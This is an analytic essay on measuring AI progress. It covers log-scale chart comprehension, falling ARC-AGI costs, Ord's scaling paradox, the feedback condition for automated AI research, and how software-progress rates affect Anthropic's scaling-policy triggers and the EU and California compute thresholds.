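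In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed US residents a graph of the running total of US COVID-19 deaths, assigning 1,087 people to a logarithmic vertical axis and 987 to an ordinary one. They then asked in which of two successive six-day periods the total had risen more. On the ordinary scale 84% answered correctly, compared with 41% on the logarithmic scale, which is worse than guessing. With made-up data on a fictional infection, the gap was wider, at about 92% to 10% according to the paper's regression.

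Mother Jones' *Chart Trivia* (2020) called the first result odd, arguing that the later week will always have more deaths. That is true of the running total but not of the increase, which the question was about.

Participants also predicted the total a week ahead. The average guess was 71,250 in the logarithmic group and 63,429 in the ordinary group, and the actual figure was 54,256. Both averages were too high, but the ordinary scale reduced the error.

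The paper's claim that the scale changes policy preferences is less convincing. Without control variables, the two groups did not differ significantly in their support for closing businesses, how long they would keep them closed, or their willingness to wear masks. Differences appeared once Romano and colleagues added controls, but the scale affected some of those controls, such as whether the person had understood the graph.

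Other experiments disagree about whether logarithmic axes do harm. In *Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment*, Ryan and Evers found that people who saw a logarithmic axis predicted growth less accurately, thought COVID-19 less dangerous and supported fewer measures against it. Education weakened these effects but did not remove them. Sevi and colleagues, cited by Romano and colleagues, found that the scale did not affect Canadian respondents.

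These studies tested the general public on charts with a logarithmic vertical axis, so they don't measure how forecasters read AI charts with a logarithmic horizontal axis. But most people in the logarithmic group misjudged whether the later increase was larger, and readers of those AI charts have to make the same judgment about increases in cost.

### The o3 result on ARC-AGI

In December 2024, OpenAI previewed its o3 model, which did far better on the ARC-AGI puzzles than any earlier language model. GPT-4o had scored 5% and o1 up to 32%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle, at $26 a puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, at $4,560 a puzzle. ARC Prize, which runs the test, has revised these costs twice, using the prices of other OpenAI models. Ord used an earlier figure of about $3,000 a puzzle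 for the 1,024-attempt setting.

Many people concluded that three months of progress had taken AI from 32% to 88%. Ord objected that nobody had tested the two models at the same cost. The most expensive o3 run used over 1,000 times as much compute as the low-compute version of o1, and cost about $3,000 for a task that an untrained person would do for $3. OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles.

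To convert the cost gap into time, Ord assumed that better algorithms cut the compute needed by 3x a year and that compute gets 1.4x cheaper, which makes a fall in cost of about 4x a year. The time needed for a thousandfold fall is then

log₁₀(1,000) / log₁₀(4) = 3 / 0.60 ≈ 5 years

On this view, OpenAI had previewed what people would be able to afford in 2030. Allowing for uncertainty, Ord's best guess in January 2025 was that AI would beat o3's 88% at human-level cost in less than six years.

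It took at most 18 months. The programmer Simon Willison quotes ARC Prize's result for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, and ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026) gives the cost for a small Chinese model released in July 2026.

| Date | Model | Score | Cost per puzzle | $4,560 falling 4x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | $4,560 | $4,560 |
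| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 | $1,140 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 89.0% | $0.02 | $490 |

The cost fell by a factor of about 200,000 in 19 months, or around 2,000x a year. At Ord's rate, that fall would have taken nearly nine years. His forecast was correct as worded, since 18 months is less than six years, but the rate behind it was much too low. He had warned that a rate taken from training might not apply to inference.

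Much of the fall in cost came from starting with a very expensive run, in which the preview used 172 times as much compute to gain its last 12 percentage points. Measured from the $26 run instead, the cost fell about 1,300x, or roughly 90x a year, and the newer model also scores higher.

Developers may have trained their models for this kind of puzzle too, but that can't easily explain all of the improvement. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, the best system in ARC Prize's June 2025 comparison scored 8.6% at $1.93 a puzzle. DeepSeek's model scored 61.4% at $0.04 a puzzle. But the two tests share a format, so they are not fully independent.

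Costs on other tests have fallen more slowly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) combined historical prices with the number of tokens that models used on three benchmarks, and found that the cost of a given score fell 5x to 10x a year between April 2024 and November 2025. At those rates a thousandfold fall takes 3 to 4.3 years, so Ord's five years would have been a reasonable, slightly cautious forecast for a typical benchmark. An older Epoch AI analysis found falls of 9x to 900x a year, but it tracked the price per token and did not account for answers getting longer.

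### Progress per year and progress per dollar

Ord's point about o3 is an example of what he calls the scaling paradox. AI has improved quickly from year to year but only a little for each additional unit of resources. Users could easily see the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but it took 70 times the resources, and in most fields people would expect a visible improvement from an increase that large.

He borrows a standard from computer science, which usually treats a problem as intractable if the resources needed to solve it grow exponentially with its size. Problems whose resource needs grow as a power of their size count as manageable, but the power is rarely above 3. If accuracy is defined as one divided by prediction error, OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws imply that the data needed grows as the 11th power of accuracy and the compute as the 20th.

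To measure how much of the yearly progress came from spending more on each answer, Gundlach and colleagues fitted the trend in scores over time twice, the second time holding the cost of running the test constant. This removed about half of the progress on GPQA Diamond. Rising cost explained much less of the progress on AIME and on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, perhaps because reinforcement learning improved those skills without directly raising the cost of use. They also found that the cost of running the best models rose 3x to 18x a year, even as the cost of reaching any fixed score fell.

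#### Falling costs

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), by Jean-Stanislas Denain, is the most direct reply to Ord. Denain agrees that inference is expensive when a capability first appears, and that developers can't spread this cost over many users as they can with training. But he argues that the burden is temporary, because costs fall roughly 5x to 10x a year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, o4-mini used 43 million tokens to reach about 27% in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used only 5 million that December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about 3x in eight months. At 10x a year, a job that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years.

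Denain adds that the trend could slow if models can't shrink beyond a certain point without losing general ability, and that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small distilled models. He also points to an improvement of the kind Ord asked for. On a chart with a logarithmic x-axis, one reinforcement learning method's line was more than twice as steep as that of a common alternative, though this was at much smaller scales than o1 or o3.

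This reply works well for somebody who can wait, but a company that always wants the best model faces the rising cost that Gundlach and colleagues measured.

#### Rising value

Ord himself acknowledges that if revenue grows faster than cost as models improve, each training run can pay for the next, however slowly the benchmark scores rise. He adds that a system able to replace more than half of human labour would justify enormous spending.

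A participant in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, an online discussion with Ord, reads an OpenAI blog post as making the same case, that costs and value are both growing exponentially. The participant then tests the idea against METR's task lengths. If a task twice as long is worth exactly twice as much, doubling the task length justifies at most a doubling of cost. By the average slope of the Llama models, ten times the training compute lets a model complete tasks only about four times as long, so on this assumption the value of each task would grow more slowly than the cost of training. Training is a one-off cost, however, so a developer could still profit by selling many more tasks. The participant thinks the assumption is implausibly simple and asks for evidence on how value changes with capability, which the economic reply still lacks.

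The paradox also depends on how one measures improvement. Compute grows as the 20th power of Ord's measure of accuracy, but only as about the 1.6th power of task length on the same Llama slope. Neither measure is the only correct one, but buyers care more about finished tasks than about next-token probability.

#### Crossing a threshold

Some improvements matter because they take a system past a threshold. People solve ARC-AGI puzzles for about $5 each, by ARC Prize's estimate. A fall from $4,560 to $456 per puzzle still left o3 much too expensive to replace them, while a fall from $11.64 to $0.02 made AI far cheaper than people. On a logarithmic scale the second fall is 2.8 OOMs, but AI dropped below the human price within the first 0.4 OOM.

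Ability can have thresholds too. ARC Prize argues that no amount of additional compute would have got GPT-4 to o3's score, and Denain notes that reinforcement learning lets models do tasks they previously couldn't do however long they ran. Ord's most consequential threshold is the point at which AI systems can find better algorithms themselves. He says early believers in scaling saw that a big company could still afford a model thousands of times larger than any before, and that it might be worth the price. The argument depends on an accurate estimate of where the threshold lies, because a developer that runs out of money just short of it gets little in return.

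### What the next factor of ten costs

Each order of magnitude on a logarithmic cost axis has the same width but covers ten times as much money as the one before. Amazon's New Carlisle data centre cost $35 billion. At the same prices, one with ten times the computing power would cost $350 billion, and one with a hundred times would cost $3.5 trillion.

The number of OOMs that a developer can still buy is the logarithm of its largest possible budget divided by its present spending. Starting from $35 billion, a budget of $1 trillion buys

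log₁₀(1,000 / 35) ≈ 1.5 OOMs

Doubling the budget to $2 trillion adds only another 0.3 OOMs. If chip performance per dollar improves 1.49x a year, the rate on Epoch AI's dashboard, gaining one OOM at constant spending takes nearly six years. Going from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took 3.7 OOMs.

The same arithmetic applies to spending on inference, and it matters sooner because the bill comes with every use. Running the o3 preview on 100 puzzles cost $2,680 with six attempts per puzzle and $456,000 with 1,024. The more expensive run scored 11.8 percentage points higher, a gain of about 5.3 points per OOM of spending. If that slope had continued, gaining another 5.3 points would have cost a total of $4.6 million, and gaining 5.3 more, for a score of about 98%, would have cost $46 million. These estimates are optimistic, since scores usually level off near the top.

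Developers reached that score with better models instead. ARC Prize's *Results* lists several systems at 98.5% by November 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The hardest tests are still expensive, but a change of method can raise the score while lowering the cost. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% for $26,000 when the surrounding software let it carry forward only its own notes. With software that also preserved its reasoning between requests, the same model scored 99.9% for $19,000.

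## Decisions that turn on the factor: automated research and compute thresholds

Whether software improves 3x or 10x a year matters most when a conclusion depends on which side of a threshold a number falls. One threshold separates AI research that would keep speeding itself up from AI research that would slow down again. Others are the amounts of compute at which a company has promised to test a model or a law begins to apply.

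### The feedback condition

Better algorithms make AI models more capable, and more capable models help researchers find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would accelerate AI progress by itself, with no growth in the number of researchers or in training compute. They find that three numbers must multiply to more than 1:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

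The first number, the return to research, is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. Research effort combines the work of people, the work of AI models and the compute for experiments. The second number is the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The third is the number of ECI points a model gains when algorithms become e times (about 2.7x) as efficient. Each round of improvement leads to a larger one if the product of these three numbers is above 1, and to a smaller one if it is below 1.

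Past growth rates give an estimate of the return. Suppose research effort grows at a rate g_R and algorithmic efficiency at a rate g_A. The extra effort speeds up progress in proportion to g_R, by a × g_R a year. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which slows progress by b × g_A a year. If progress has been steady, the two effects cancel:

a × g_R = b × g_A, so a / b = g_A / g_R

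The ratio a / b is the return to research. For g_A, Cunningham and colleagues use the 2024 estimate that algorithms improve 3x a year. They assume that research effort also grows 3x a year, because staff at leading AI companies have grown 2x to 3x a year and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3x a year. The return is then ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

Their value for the third number is 6.5, so the second must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each additional ECI point must raise research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

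Each additional ECI point is estimated to raise productivity by about 9%. In a 2026 survey by Anthropic, its staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 ECI points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Studies at that time had not clearly found any benefit, so the estimate spreads the whole fourfold gain over those 16 points, which gives ln 4 / 16 = 0.087 per point. With this estimate, the product of the three numbers is 0.56, well short of 1.

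Cunningham and colleagues think 4x is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported a gain of 1.4x to 2x, which would give only 2% to 4% per point. Faster coding also speeds up only part of research. But an average over 16 points can hide a rising trend, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the latest points to be worth more than the earlier ones.

### From 3x to 10x

The paper also lists estimates of 3.5x and 10x for software progress, but its calibration uses only 3x. With everything else fixed, the next table applies the same formula to other rates, including 2x and 50x, the ends of Anson Ho's range.

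| Software progress per year | Return to research | Required gain in research effort per ECI point | Product at the estimated 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 0.63 | 24% | 0.36 |
| 3x | 1.00 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 3.5x | 1.14 | 13% | 0.64 |
| 10x | 2.10 | 7% | 1.18 |
| 50x | 3.56 | 4% | 2.01 |

The conclusion reverses at about 7x a year. At 10x, the required gain is smaller than the estimated gain, so AI progress would already be accelerating by itself.

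That result would not hold if research effort grew 3.7x a year instead of 3x, because the product would fall back below 1 even with software improving 10x. Effort may well be growing that fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues keep 3x partly because their figure for software progress dates from 2024, before this surge. That reason doesn't apply to Ho's guess of 10x, which dates from 2026.

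The 10x case also fails a consistency check. With a slope of 6.5, software alone would add 15 ECI points a year, but the best score has risen by only 14 a year. The lower Llama slope of 9 points per order of magnitude (OOM) fits that trend better, but each ECI point would then have to raise research effort by 12%, again more than the estimated 9%. Once growth in compute is included, the original 3x calibration also overshoots the trend, at about 18 points a year, and the 10x version gives about 25.

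The loop weakens further if algorithmic gains depend on growth in compute, because the condition assumes that training compute stays fixed. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the possibility that algorithms would improve half as fast without that growth. This would halve the return to research, which Forethought thinks could very plausibly prevent the acceleration. In the table's 10x case, the return would fall from 2.1 to 1.05 and the required gain would rise back to 15%.

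Another reason to doubt that progress would keep accelerating is that much of past progress may have come from better data. Developers have improved their data largely by drawing on human experts and human-written software, and neither can teach a model much once it surpasses people. Forethought expects this to slow progress without stopping the acceleration, because every advance would be delayed by about the same proportion. Suppose three successive advances would have taken 12, 8 and 5 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 12 and 7.5 months, and each is still shorter than the last. But if data became harder to improve with every advance, the delays would grow and the advances could stop getting shorter.

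In Epoch AI's Gradient Updates, Ho weighs the same two corrections. His 10x estimate implies a higher return to research, while scale dependence implies a lower one. After studying the question, he thinks a runaway acceleration is less likely than he did before, but he doesn't think limited compute rules it out.

A product above 1 might not last, either. Suppose the cost of training has two equal parts, and AI can help with only one of them. Making that part 1,000 times cheaper would cut the total cost by just under half, a gain of almost 2x. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

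### Forecasts of five or six OOMs in a year

Forecasters who expect a large acceleration often express it in OOMs of effective compute. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gives a median forecast of about 6 OOMs of software progress, a millionfold gain, in the first year after AI fully automates research at an AI company, if the company goes as fast as it can. By full automation he means that removing all but five or ten of the human researchers would slow progress by less than 5%.

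| Forecaster | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt (2025) | At least 6 OOMs in the first year after full automation | About 50% |
| Ho (2026) | 5 OOMs of software progress in a year, if AI automates research | About 15% |
| Experts in a METR study (2025) | Growth of effective compute triples by 2029 | 20% (median) |
| Superforecasters in the same study | Growth of effective compute triples by 2029 | 8% |

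Greenblatt and Ho disagree, since anyone with a median of 6 OOMs must give more than even odds to at least 5. The METR study asked experts and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) about a much smaller acceleration. At Greenblatt's usual rate of 15x a year, tripled growth would be about 3,400x a year, or 3.5 OOMs. But the METR forecasts also include the chance that AI won't have automated research by 2029, so they can't be compared directly with Greenblatt's and Ho's. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

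How extreme a forecast is depends on the normal rate of progress. At 3x a year, 5 OOMs is 10.5 years of software progress, and at 10x a year it is five. A forecast of 5 OOMs in one year therefore implies a tenfold acceleration at the lower rate and a fivefold acceleration at the higher one. Greenblatt describes his 6 OOMs as five years of overall progress, which includes the usual growth in compute. At his own estimate of 4.5x a year for algorithms, 6 OOMs is about nine years of software progress.

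The experimental evidence so far concerns much smaller gains. In July 2026, METR published a comparison of AI agents and people at speeding up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. People's improvements cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speedup, and their returns diminished much more slowly. But when Anthropic compared its researchers' decisions with Claude's, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models. Choosing well between research options matters for large gains, but neither result shows that an AI system could find five OOMs of gains in a year.

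### A company trigger in effective compute

In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic promised to fully assess a model for dangerous capabilities whenever the model was "notably more capable" than the last one fully assessed. A model met this standard if automated tests in risk-relevant fields showed a gain of 4x or more in effective compute, or if there had been six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out a model's capabilities. Anthropic counted these improvements in calendar time because it had no metric for their effect.

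Anthropic used the usual definition of effective compute, which is based on a pre-trained model's performance on relevant tasks. It planned to measure this on a weighted mix of datasets in fields such as coding and science, but called the method an open research question. The 4x trigger is 0.6 orders of magnitude, or roughly 4 to 9 ECI points.

The interval between assessments depends on the rate of software progress. Anthropic assumed that training compute grew 4.2x a year. If algorithms improved 3x a year, effective compute would rise 4x every 6.6 months. At 10x, the interval would be 4.5 months, and the company would need almost three full assessments a year instead of two. Teams would then have less time for each one, and Anthropic had already lengthened an earlier three-month interval because it left too little time for thorough testing and better methods. The 4.5-month interval is an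 extreme case, however, because Ho's 10x includes post-training gains, which Anthropic accounted for by elapsed time rather than effective compute.

The policy also required much stronger security if AI dramatically accelerated AI progress. Anthropic defined this as two years of normal progress in one, with normal progress meaning the average from 2018 to early 2024. It estimated that average as

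4.2 (compute) × 2.8 (algorithms) × 3 (post-training) ≈ 35x a year

and put the threshold at 35², which it rounded to about 1,000x. The last factor was an informal estimate. Squaring the yearly rate also squares any error in it. If all software progress together had been 3x a year, the normal rate would have been 12.6x and the threshold about 160x. If it had been 10x, the threshold would have been about 1,800x. A company that waited for 1,000x when the normal rate was really 12.6x would not act until it saw 2.7 years of progress in one.

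Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective in July 2026, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, plus an extra analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. The threshold for automated research still includes a doubling of the rate of progress, but sets no fixed factor. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithms each improve 3x a year, so a year at the normal rate gives 9x and a year at double the rate gives 81x. If algorithms improved 10x a year instead, the same definition would give 30x and 900x.

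A relative definition keeps a doubtful number out of the policy, but Anthropic still has to measure progress. It compares the new rate of progress with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI, and must judge it plausible that automation caused much of the increase. It can also declare the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which requires no estimate of effective compute. Anthropic says it rewrote the policy mainly because of competition between developers, so the change isn't evidence that the 4x trigger had failed.

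### Laws that count operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Neither law adjusts the count for better algorithms.

The EU's lawmakers described training compute as one of several rough guides to capability, and they gave the European Commission the power to change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. The main advantage of a raw compute count is that developers can calculate it and outsiders can check it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors could locate the chips, have each data centre keep a record of its computing jobs, rerun a sample of those jobs, and confirm that the chip-hours unaccounted for were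 too few for a forbidden training run. Inspectors could do all of this without knowing how good the developer's algorithms are.

A legal limit on effective compute would require an agreed rate of algorithmic progress. Suppose a law set the limit at 10²⁵ FLOP, measured by the training methods of the year it passed, and two years later a developer trained a model with 10²⁴ FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency had grown 3x a year, the run would count as 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the limit. At 10x a year, it would count as 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the limit. The developer and the regulator could each cite a published estimate of the rate, and they would also have to agree on a baseline and a set of tests.

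But as software improves, the same number of operations produces a more capable model. The next table gives the compute needed to match a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train when the law passed.

| Years after the law passed | Software improves 3x a year | Software improves 10x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 10²³ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 10²² |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 10²¹ |

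If training efficiency improves 3x a year, the compute needed to match a model trained at the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold falls by one OOM every 2.1 years. At 10x a year, it falls by one OOM every year. A training run of GPT-3's size would match the original 10²⁵ FLOP model after 3.2 years at the slower rate and after 18 months at the faster one. The compute needed to match a model at California's threshold falls at the same rate, but starts at 10²⁶ FLOP.

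The faster estimates are more relevant for this purpose. A regulator worried about dangerous models below the compute threshold needs to know how quickly followers can match an existing capability, and MIRI estimated that catch-up progress at 16x to 60x a year.

In Ho's example, soon after the best models can help a novice develop a biological weapon, novices may be able to afford to train such a model themselves. If such a model initially cost $100 million to train, software progress alone would cut the cost to $100,000 in 6.3 years at 3x a year, or in three years at 10x a year. Governments would have about half as long to prepare at the faster rate.

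Growth in computing power causes the opposite problem. The EU's threshold was about half of GPT-4's training compute, so at first it applied only to models near the frontier. Vladimir Nesov estimates that the largest training runs of 2026 use 130 times the EU's threshold and 13 times California's. If all the chips at Amazon's New Carlisle data centre worked on one run at 40% of their peak speed, they would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about ten hours. A regulator who wants to supervise only the most advanced developers would therefore have to raise the threshold, while one who wants to cover every model above a given level of capability would have to lower it.

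Lowering the compute threshold on a schedule would make the law depend again on the uncertain rate of software progress. If legislators divided the threshold by 3 every year and software improved 10x a year, the threshold would be 123 times too high after four years. If they divided it by 10 and software improved 3x a year, it would be 123 times too low, and at 10²¹ FLOP it would cover training runs that used a quarter of GPT-2's compute. The AI Act offers a way around this choice because the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on other evidence, including its benchmark results and number of users.
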